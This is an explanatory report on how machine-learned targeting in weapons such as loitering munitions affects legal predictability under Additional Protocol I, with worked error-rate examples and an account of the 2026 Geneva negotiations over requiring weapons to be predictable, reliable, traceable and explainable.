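# Which AI safety research would make machine-learned weapons predictable enough for the law

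## What is a learned weapon, and what does it mean to predict one?

A learned weapon is a weapon in which a machine-learning model helps find, select or engage a target. The model may run on a drone and pick out armoured vehicles in a video feed, or on a computer at headquarters and mark places on a map for an officer to look at. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, some still in development and many already deployed. One is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target. It reportedly has AI-based targeting, and Russia has used it widely in Ukraine.

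The law of war requires people to anticipate what a weapon will do, both when a state adopts it and when a commander uses it. This is harder when the weapon relies on a learned model. Several kinds of AI safety research might make it easier, such as training models to cope with unfamiliar conditions or building separate monitors that can stop them. It isn't clear whether this research would answer the lawyers' questions or only make the weapons hit the right target more often, partly because people use "predict" to mean several different things.

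### How a model comes to recognise a target

Suppose engineers want a model that recognizes howitzers, artillery guns that many armies mount on a tracked chassis. They start with thousands of images, each labeled by a person as a howitzer, truck or tractor. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. It takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The weights are random at first, so the initial scores are worthless.

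Training corrects the weights over and over. For each image, the training software compares the scores with the label and computes a penalty, called the loss. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the score for the right label. If the picture shows a howitzer and the network gives "howitzer" 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The software then works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and shifts it slightly in that direction. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After enough rounds, the scores mostly match the labels. The engineers then freeze the weights and count the errors on images held out of training.

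To turn the network's score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which the weapon treats an object as a target. Lowering the threshold makes the weapon miss fewer howitzers but mistake more tractors for them, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the network separates the two perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors.

Nobody in this process wrote down what a howitzer looks like. Arthur Holland Michel, who has studied military AI for UNIDIR (the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research), contrasted this with older AI in *Mysterious Machines* (2020), a public Carnegie Council webinar. He said the older systems ran on rules of the form "If this happens, then I will do this", whereas even specialists struggle to explain what a system trained on data does with its input. Israel's Harpy, a weapon of the late 1980s that homes in on radar emissions,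 is one of the older kind. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe weapons of its generation as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. An engineer who knows the homing rule can work out how the Harpy would respond to a radar it has never been tested on.

The same engineer could print out every weight of the howitzer network and still not know how it recognises a howitzer, because no single weight need stand for "barrel". The network may even be responding to something that appeared alongside howitzers in the training pictures, such as camouflage netting or churned mud. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), that users often cannot find out how such a system reached its output, and that image-recognition networks make mistakes no human would make. Simmons-Edler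 and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use.

A frozen network produces the same score for the same image every time, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. But people have no quicker way to learn the score than running the network, and they cannot run it in advance on battlefield images that do not exist yet.

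### Autonomy and learning are separate properties

Discussion of these weapons usually focuses on autonomy, which is a different property from learning. States have negotiated over autonomy in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) keeps a running draft. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines such a system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening as it does so. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or if it can be used without killing anybody. The agreement was provisional, and the wording has since changed. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote a 2026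 version that refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They think this is also too broad, since even a weapon built to hit only equipment can kill people when debris from its target falls on a town.

Neither definition mentions machine learning. Lundgren and Wood point out that the broad definitions most states and campaigners use count some decades-old weapons as autonomous, including missile interceptors and even landmines. A landmine selects and engages targets without an operator but uses no machine learning. A weapon can also use machine learning without being autonomous, as when a model marks likely howitzers on a screen for an officer to approve or reject. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a two-part test. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentification, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, whether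 or not a human oversees it. This report uses "learned weapon" in close to the same sense. The hardest cases are weapons that are both learned and autonomous, because no person looks at the model's output before the strike.

Nearly all of the research that could help assumes that the model finished learning before it was fielded. A weapon could in principle go on adjusting its weights in use, but then the model in use would no longer be the one that was tested. Lundgren and Wood judge that such a system "almost certainly" could not undergo the testing that militaries must do before fielding a weapon. Under the Geneva draft, states should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Even if the weights stay fixed, the model's error rate can rise when conditions change, for example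 when the enemy repaints his vehicles.

### A munition that looks for howitzers

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Each munition destroys itself when it strikes, so suppose a batch of them all carry the same frozen model, which recognises 95% of howitzers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for howitzers. They search an area that holds 200 vehicles, 10 of which are howitzers. Between them, they examine each vehicle once and strike whatever the model flags.

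On average they strike 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 howitzers and 0.01 × 190 = 1.9 other vehicles. That makes 11.4 strikes, of which 1.9 are wrong: one in six. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for the chance that a flagged vehicle really is a howitzer:

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

Here 0.05 and 0.95 in the second places are the shares of howitzers and of other vehicles in the area. A manufacturer could advertise this model, quite truthfully, as right about 98.8% of the vehicles it examines (it misses half a howitzer and wrongly flags 1.9 other vehicles, on average, out of 200). Both figures are correct. The gap between them arises because the other vehicles outnumber the howitzers nineteen to one, so that a small error rate has a great many chances to do harm. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, and it depends on the area at least as much as on the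 weapon. With the model unchanged and only the number of howitzers among the 200 vehicles varying, the averages are:

| Howitzers present | Howitzers struck | Other vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 100% |

The bottom row is what happens when the intelligence was wrong and the howitzers left yesterday.

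"Wrong" here means only that the vehicle was not a howitzer. It might be an army supply truck, which the attacker could perhaps have struck lawfully anyway, or an ambulance, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone.

An average also doesn't show how much the number of mistakes varies between searches. If each of the 190 other vehicles had an independent 1% chance of being struck by mistake, about 15% of such searches would end with no wrong strike and about 12% with four or more. But there is little reason to expect a frozen model's mistakes to be independent. If it mistakes one mobile crane for a howitzer, it will probably mistake the next crane of that make for one too, and every munition in the batch has the same fault. A weapon with a 1% error rate could therefore make no mistakes in nine searches out of ten and strike nineteen cranes in the tenth. The Geneva Centre for Security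 Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) includes latent failure modes, faults that go unnoticed until particular circumstances trigger them, among the problems that AI weapons will share with self-driving cars.

If the test figures hold in the area of the attack, its planners can predict fairly well how many strikes will go wrong, but not which ones.

### What "predict" can mean

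Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, notes that engineers have traditionally judged weapons by this standard. The 95% and the 1% are reliability figures. The stated conditions matter a great deal, and *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* goes further, arguing that a system should never be called reliable in general, only reliable for a particular task when used by a particular user. The table above supports this, since a weapon that could be called reliable against an artillery park is dangerous on a road with two howitzers on it.

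Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the extent to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This includes wrong outcomes as well as right ones, so an error that everybody foresaw counts as predictable.

People who ask whether a learned weapon is predictable may want to know different things. A procurement officer wants to know whether the weapon will perform in the field as it did in tests. UNIDIR, announcing a 2021 report by Holland Michel on data problems, warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to. An operator wants to know what the weapon will do next. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, found that users have more trouble anticipating a system's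 actions as the system and its surroundings grow more complex. After a strike, an investigator wants to know whether those responsible had reasonably anticipated its effects. A forecast can answer one of these questions and fail to answer another. The howitzer munition, for example, may have a well-known error rate while its individual strikes remain unpredictable.

The ICRC paper also distinguishes two senses of predicting a system. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, and in the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome. A landmine is about as predictable as a weapon can be in the narrow sense, since pressure on the plate sets it off, but whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it. According to the ICRC, every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning makes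 a weapon less predictable in the narrow sense too. This seems the most useful of these distinctions for judging safety research, because it separates unpredictability that comes from the model from unpredictability that would remain if the model were perfectly transparent.

A system can be reliable even when its individual actions are completely unpredictable. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, staged a simulated dogfight in which an AI beat a US Air Force pilot five to nil. Many observers had expected the AI to win but were impressed by how aggressively and unconventionally it flew. Five bouts are thin evidence of reliability, but a spectator could have predicted the winner without being able to predict any of the AI's turns.

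Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp why a system acts as it does and what it will do next. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs it with predictability, so that an AI system should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can follow. In the crane example, test crews who have watched the model flag one make of crane fifty times out of fifty can predict what it will do at the fifty-first, but they may still have no idea why. Without the reason, they cannot tell whether the model would also flag a drilling rig or a fire engine with its ladder up.

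The definition needs the phrase "a particular person" because the engineer who trained the network may understand it fairly well, while the soldier who launches the munition may not understand it at all. Spazian and colleagues, summarising Holland Michel's report, say that predictability and understandability both depend on who is using the system and where, so neither is fixed or measurable on a universal scale. A specification sheet therefore can't list a weapon's predictability the way it lists its range or weight.

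The law deals with prediction through foreseeability, which is what the people responsible could reasonably have expected. Unlike predictability, it depends on those people and the information available to them as well as on the machine. The howitzer munition illustrates what Spazian and colleagues call the "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a harm that nobody could specifically have anticipated, yet all autonomous systems fail, and that fact may itself be grounds for anticipating harm, even when the time and manner are unknown. Holland Michel, in UNIDIR's announcement of his 2021 report, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is fair for a particular failure but goes too far for the failure rate, at least where good test figures exist and the area resembles the one where the testers obtained them.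 A planner who has those figures and a rough count of the vehicles can foresee about two wrong strikes, and a planner who lacks the figures could have foreseen the same by asking for them.

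## What does the law of war require people to foresee?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on how armed forces may attack. Several of its articles require someone to make a judgment about the future. They differ in who must make it, when, and whether that person must foresee what the weapon will do or the harm that will follow. None of the articles discussed here uses the word "predictable", and states are still arguing in Geneva about whether a new text should.

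### The forecasts in Additional Protocol I

Article 36 applies earliest. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by other international law that binds the state. The state's reviewers often make this forecast years before anybody fires the weapon, and they assess a type of weapon rather than a particular attack. They must foresee both the weapon's behaviour and the resulting harm, because the other rules they apply deal with one or the other.

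Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are those liable to strike military targets and civilians without distinction. Paragraph (b) prohibits using a means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". A military objective is, roughly, an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage at the time. Paragraph (b) concerns the machine's action, such as whether the munition will attack howitzers. Paragraph (c) concerns harm, and covers weapons whose effects people cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A bomb full of contagious bacteria could satisfy (b) by landing exactly on a barracks but fail (c) because the disease would still spread to the town.

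Article 51(5)(b), the proportionality rule, prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and both depend on more than the machine's action.

In the howitzer example, the area contains 10 howitzers and 190 other vehicles. Suppose a third of the other vehicles are civilian, with two people in each, and a strike kills everyone inside. The 1.9 wrong strikes would then kill 1.9 × 1/3 × 2 ≈ 1.3 civilians on average. If one howitzer in five has a civilian standing fatally close to it, the 9.5 correct strikes would kill another 9.5 × 0.2 = 1.9. More than half of the 3.2 expected deaths therefore come from correct strikes, and even a perfect model would only reduce the total to 2. The planner needs the model's error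 rates for this calculation, but most of the other numbers have to come from people who have been watching the valley.

Planners must also count indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts no limit on how distant or delayed this harm may be, provided it is reasonably foreseeable.

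Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. They must also choose weapons and methods that, as far as feasible, avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack that they should expect to be disproportionate. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. To minimise harm, planners have to compare the available weapons, which requires some idea of what each would do. The ICRC thinks the rule might require a planner to use a drone whose crew looks at every target instead of an autonomous weapon, if such a drone were available for the same job.

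Under Article 57(2)(b), the people carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the expected civilian harm has become excessive. They must therefore keep forecasting after launch. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that runs a centre on the law of war, says that forces cannot rely only on their earlier estimates and must take account of changes on the ground. But if the munition sends nothing back to its operators, very little can become apparent to them. A loitering munition may circle for hours while civilians drive into the area. Gunners can't recall a shell, and nobody regards shells as unlawful for that reason, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two.

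The ICRC argues that designers should let the user monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Failing that, the weapon should destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves a military purpose. In the ICRC's view, neither these features nor instructions issued before the attack are enough on their own to fulfil the user's duty to take precautions.

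### One attack or many?

Almost all of these rules apply to "attacks", but it is unclear what counts as one attack when a batch of munitions searches a valley for targets for an afternoon. The ICRC treats each selection and strike as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. A person makes the last decision at activation, so the user must assess every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and period of use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC cites as a precedent the 1996 rules on landmines, under which several of an attacker's usual duties apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

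Some states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, insist that military advantage should be assessed over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are really part of one attack, as when loitering munitions hit radars during a single assault on an air-defence system.

If the whole search is one attack, the planner might treat damage to civilian vehicles from the 1.9 wrong strikes as incidental harm and weigh it against nine or ten destroyed howitzers. If each strike is a separate attack, a strike on a bus brings no military advantage that could justify it. The position paper gives a similar example, in which a user launches a weapon against enemy troop carriers although civilian vehicles nearby "could reasonably be expected to trigger" it. The ICRC calls that an indiscriminate attack. On this reading, good test figures count against the planner because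 they show that some wrong strikes should be expected. Research that improves prediction may therefore help people establish that an attack would be unlawful.

Planners also have to foresee whether the target will still be lawful when the weapon strikes. A howitzer remains a military objective throughout an attack, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front is one only while they are using it. A planner who sends munitions after such trucks must therefore predict what the trucks will be doing as well as what the model will recognise, and a better image classifier doesn't help with the first prediction. This difficulty is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

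### What a reasonable commander could expect

The usual test for a disproportionate attack is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable-commander standard, and it doesn't require certainty. It appears in the 2003 judgment in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo.

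The law of war doesn't judge commanders by hindsight. If a school bus drives into a valley against all previous patterns and a munition hits it, the planner hasn't broken the law merely because the children died. The law gives much less protection to planners who didn't try to find out what was likely to happen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) maintains that planners must do everything feasible to obtain information that allows a meaningful assessment of the consequences, and must keep that information current up to the launch. *Principle of precautions*, a page in a legal reference work by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, adds that an operation generally requires more care as the risk to civilians rises.

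Some of this information is about the weapon itself. The ICRC wants users to understand its sensors, its target profile (the set of sensed features that makes it treat something as a target), and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect it. The paper compares this to a commander needing to know that a bomb steers by GPS when the enemy is sending out false GPS signals. The equivalent fact about the howitzer network is harder to identify because no engineer gave the network a rule to follow.

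In practice, commanders learn much of what they know about a weapon from others. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues to them are lawful, within any limits that the legal review or the instructions for use set. This seems right, since an artillery officer can hardly audit a neural network. The commander's forecast of what the machine will do is therefore only as good as the reviewers' forecast, though the commander still has to find out what is in the target area.

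The treaty doesn't specify how probable a harm must be before people should "expect" it, so it is unclear whether a reasonable commander should plan for the average of about two wrong strikes or for an unlucky search with four or more. The average is the natural reading when errors are small and scattered. It is a poor guide for the model that mistakes cranes for howitzers, because that model's errors come all at once. A commander who knew about that fault, or could easily have learned of it, would have to ask whether there were cranes in the area.

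### Which states must follow these rules

The vast majority of states have joined Additional Protocol I, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. Russia, which uses the Lancet, is a party. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not, and several of them make or use weapons with autonomous functions.

Most of the treaty's rules also bind states that haven't joined it, because they are part of customary law. Customary law forms when states follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the ban on indiscriminate weapons (Rule 71), the ban on indiscriminate attacks (Rules 11 to 13), proportionality (Rule 14) and the duties of precaution, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack (Rules 15 to 21). According to an ICRC casebook, the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities cover civil wars as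 well as wars between states.

The United States government disputed the study's methods in 2006, so it may not accept every rule as the ICRC words it, but it does accept proportionality. Boothby notes that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* deals with the same obligation to avoid indiscriminate attacks through the proportionality rule. An American reviewer might therefore ask whether people can determine reliably enough if a system complies with that rule, while a European reviewer asks whether people can direct the system.

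Article 36 is less clearly binding on all states. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (ICRC, 2006) says only that the duty "arguably" applies to all of them, on the ground that a state forbidden to use illegal weapons must find out which weapons are illegal. That is a good argument for conducting reviews, but it doesn't show that customary law requires the procedure in Article 36. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, under Pentagon policy.

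### How a legal review works

Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. Most states known to have a procedure have put it under their defence ministry. The reviewer may be one official or a committee, but the ICRC guide recommends drawing on engineers, doctors and environmental specialists as well as military lawyers. It also recommends reviewing the weapon at the design stage, again during development, and in any case before the state signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and can't simply adopt the seller's opinion.

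The reviewers first check whether any treaty or customary rule bans or restricts that kind of weapon, as with poison or blinding lasers. If none does, they turn to the general rules, including those on indiscriminate attacks and proportionality, which require evidence about how the weapon performs. The guide lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism (including its failure rates), the area the weapon covers, and whether users can confine its foreseeable effects to the target or control them in time and space. Reviewers should have the power to order tests if the evidence isn't good enough.

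People have to foresee the weapon's "normal or expected use". The ICRC guide explains that a state need not analyse every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. Limiting the review to expected use leaves out little of interest for a rifle, but it may decide whether a learned weapon passes. The model trained on forest scenes, for example, might pass a review for use in forests and fail one for use in deserts. Reviewers therefore need to know the operating conditions, meaning the places, times, weather, target types and surroundings for which the evidence about the weapon holds. Boothby concludes that testers will have to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will meet in its intended use. If that use changes, somebody has to take legal advice again.

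Reviewers can approve a weapon with restrictions, which the armed forces write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. For the howitzer munition, they might permit launches only against artillery positions that a person has observed within the past hour, and only where there is no civilian traffic. They might also require changes to the weapon before they approve it. According to the guide, if they find that the law prohibits the weapon altogether, the state must stop the purchase or development.

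Outsiders rarely find out what satisfied the reviewers. States that belong to the Protocol must tell one another about their procedures if asked, but they have no duty to publish their findings, and the weapon itself is often secret. Outsiders therefore cannot look up, for example, the error rate at which a government rejected a targeting model. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only "a limited number of States" with any review procedure. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) describes the review of AI systems as a significant legal and practical challenge, and looks for lessons in how states review cyber weapons, which also change after states acquire them.

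### Is an unpredictable weapon indiscriminate?

The ICRC position paper argues that existing law already rules out some learned weapons. Customary law prohibits weapons that people cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. To direct a weapon, the user must be able to anticipate what it will strike. Some systems are so opaque that neither the reviewer nor the user can understand, predict or explain their output. Using one is "tantamount to blind firing", so the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful however carefully a commander uses it. The ICRC thinks this applies most strongly to models that go on learning during an attack, and extends the argument to complex swarms, whose behaviour people can forecast only as a spread of probabilities. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) relates two paragraphs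 of the draft Geneva text to the same prohibition.

Ordinary weapons also miss and malfunction. Shells scatter around the aim point, some bombs fail to explode, and guided missiles occasionally lose their target and hit something else. Armies can forecast where a shell will land only as a spread of probabilities, and lawyers don't infer that all artillery is indiscriminate. The ICRC's review guide lists failure rates among the things to examine, which makes sense only if some failure rates are acceptable. The guide also quotes an older ICRC commentary that describes the forbidden kind of weapon as "so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage". A model that is right about 98.8% of vehicles doesn't inevitably cause such damage.

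Boothby partly supports this reply. He expects states to treat an AI system's trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and the level they require to depend on the job and the consequences of failure. He notes that humans make mistakes too, but he thinks people can usually understand a human error and learn from it, whereas they may not discover in time, or ever, what went wrong inside a network. He also raises the possibility that a system did well in tests for the wrong reasons and will later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

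There is another difference, which concerns where the errors fall. Gunners measure scatter by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the scatter follows a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, the share of rounds landing farther away than a distance r is

2^(−(r/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 100 metres, about 6% of rounds land more than 200 metres from the aim point and only about 0.2% land more than 300 metres away. In practice, somewhat more rounds land far from the target because crews sometimes enter the wrong coordinates. Even so, a village two kilometres away is fairly safe, and the commander knows it. The howitzer munition can mistakenly hit anything that resembles a howitzer to the model, anywhere in the search area, so its mistakes don't cluster around an aim point.

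The comparison with artillery works for a learned weapon only if testers have measured its errors in conditions like those of the attack and someone has limited its reach. Where both are true, the ICRC's argument from opacity seems too strong. Testers can establish what a frozen model tends to strike without being able to explain it, and a commander can protect the village from its mistakes by setting a search area that excludes the village. Where nobody has measured the errors, or the model keeps changing during the attack, the comparison fails and "blind firing" is a reasonable description. The ICRC itself recommends limits on the area and duration of use, which would make the weapon's effects much easier to foresee even if the model remained opaque.

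The Protocol's forecasts give a reviewer or commander four questions to answer about a learned weapon:

| Legal question | Rule | Who must foresee, and when | What they must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would its use be prohibited in some or all circumstances? | Article 36 | The state's reviewers, before adoption | The weapon's behaviour and its effects in normal or expected use |
| Can it be directed and its effects limited? | Article 51(4)(b) and (c) | Reviewers for the type of weapon, commanders for each attack | What the machine will strike, and how far the harm will spread |
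| Can planners form an expectation of civilian harm and take precautions? | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a) | Those who plan or decide on the attack, before launch | Harm to civilians, compared with the military advantage and with the alternatives |
| Can an attack be cancelled or suspended? | Article 57(2)(b) | Those carrying out the attack, for as long as they can still stop it | Whether the target is still military and the expected harm still acceptable |

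## Is predictability itself a legal requirement?

The rules in Additional Protocol I require people to foresee the effects of an attack, which they can sometimes do without predicting the weapon very well. A commander who releases a munition over a plain that holds only enemy tanks doesn't need to know which tank it will hit. In 2026 the expert group in Geneva debated whether to also ask that the weapon itself be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group had all four words in its July draft but removed them from the report it adopted in early September.

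Most of the evidence of what states said about them comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. They contain obvious errors ("LAWS" usually appears as "laws"), so a delegate's exact words may have differed slightly from the transcript.

### How the four words came and went

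The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS contained none of the four words. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.) Under the draft, states were also to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. They could do so by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. This wording is about effects and the people who must foresee them, whereas "predictable" and the other three words describe the machine.

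*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants objected to the change at an online meeting in January 2026 between the group's chair and observers (states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups). They complained that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems.

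The words were back in the draft by July. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the successive drafts, and Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version contains none of the four. The paragraph numbers changed as the chair added and deleted text.

| Version | The four words | Ban on use where effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | None | Box III, paragraph 2 |
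| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | All four, in paragraph 39(c) | Paragraph 32 |
| Text under discussion on 2 September | All four, in paragraph 40(c) | Paragraph 32 |
| Revised draft, 3 September | "Explainable" dropped, the others in paragraph 39(c) | Paragraph 32 |
| Report adopted on 4–5 September | None | Unclear |

According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from Nottingham University told the group on 3 September that the draft still didn't make clear what standard a weapon had to meet, and offered definitions. The definitions of reliability and predictability were close to the usual engineering ones. Explainability would mean that people can understand the system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Traceability would mean keeping records that let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and actions.

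### Why some states objected

The United States said on 3 September that it would prefer to delete paragraph 39(c). It had a "fundamental concern" with the terminology, which it didn't explain that afternoon. It also complained that the measures in this paragraph and the two after it lacked a clear link to their purpose. It thought the text should say that the reason for understanding a weapon is to comply with the law of war. It said it was willing to keep working with the concepts. Israel supported deletion. It found it unclear what standards the words set or how they related to compliance, and it disliked "traceable" most.

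The United Kingdom had made a milder version of the point a day earlier. It said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no "distinct legal meaning", though engineers and governments use them widely. It wanted "sufficiently" added before "predictable", but didn't ask the group to delete the whole clause. It also thought the text would be clearer without "traceable". Diplomats might take "traceable" to mean that a strike can be traced back to an accountable person. According to the British delegate, engineers use it to mean that the data and decision logic behind an output can be reconstructed, which is nearly the same as explaining the output.

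Turkey objected on technical grounds. Its delegate said that absolute predictability isn't a realistic standard for learning systems, and that the clause could be read literally as requiring a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system, including human operators. The chair's redraft had put "adequately" before "reliable" but moved "predictable" later in the sentence, where nothing qualified it. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan had already asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently". This disagreement looks resolvable, because Pakistan, which defended the clause, agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable and said it was open to any qualifier.

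Australia also said that the predictability should be sufficient to inform human judgement and ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with the law. This is more useful than asking only for adequate predictability, since a tester who has to certify a weapon as "adequately predictable" needs to know what somebody will use the prediction for.

Russia's reasons are harder to establish. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Yet when the group went through the draft on 3 September, Russia's only comment on paragraph 39 was that its clause on testing was too long. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the Russian delegate saying the following week that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions or restrictions.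 That view would give Russia little reason to support a new requirement of predictability, but it doesn't show that Russia asked for the words to be removed.

### Why others defended the words

Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law of war without being able to predict a system's effects, for instance when assessing collateral damage. Peru considered the four properties key to compliance, and Spain called all of them except reliability cornerstones of it. Mexico said they were also a foundation for human control and accountability. Ukraine argued that the clause was "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user or commander would want a reliable and predictable system anyway. They probably would, but armies also want weapons that are cheap, fast and available in large numbers, and a buyer may give up some predictability to get them.

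Pakistan argued for "traceable" on the grounds that states cannot ensure accountability without it. This argument has less to do with foresight than the others. A log of what the munition's sensors detected helps an investigator after a strike and may help the next planner, but it can't help the planner who launched the munition.

The division doesn't follow membership of Additional Protocol I, which Pakistan, like the United States and Israel, hasn't joined.

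In a joint statement on 2 September, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) agreed with the defenders about the substance and with some of the critics about the drafting. They said that no treaty on the law of war makes predictability a separate requirement, but that it is an "implicit operational necessity" because the duties of precaution and proportionality presuppose that someone can foresee the effects of an attack. They proposed writing the substance of each of the four terms into the paragraph where it would serve a purpose, instead of listing the terms together in one clause.

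In their view, much of this had already happened. The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and biased data covered much of reliability. The requirement that people understand the weapon's expected use and anticipated effects covered explainability. Traceability was covered least, so they suggested a new sentence telling states to keep operational logs. The group could then drop the clause on the four words and still achieve most of its purpose.

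### What the group adopted, and what followed

The group decides by consensus, so a few determined objectors can remove words that most participants support. On the afternoon of 3 September, seven states spoke for keeping the surviving words and two for deleting the clause, before the chair postponed the discussion with six speakers still waiting. The parties settled the final wording in informal talks that ran from the night of Friday 4 September into the early hours of the 5th. The transcripts don't cover those talks, so they don't show who insisted on the deletion.

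It is also unclear whether the overnight deletions included the ban on using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among them, and says that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later told states that the report contained prohibitions. He also said that its measures to reduce risk were based on a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That requirement preserves part of the purpose of "explainable", but neither account mentions the ban.

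The parties may have deleted paragraph 32 or merged it with another before adopting the report. On 3 September the United States said that it had "technical concerns" about the paragraph and that the text overlapped with the paragraphs around it. A day later, according to the United Nations transcript of the last formal sitting, Turkey referred to legal reviews as paragraph 37, though they had been in paragraph 38, so the parties must have deleted or merged at least one earlier paragraph. Anyone relying on the ban should check the adopted report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

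Keeping the four words would not have made them law. Paragraph 39 used "should", as Switzerland pointed out, and the whole text was a list of elements for an instrument of undecided legal status. Turkey put on record that it understood even "must" in the report to reflect only obligations that each state already had.

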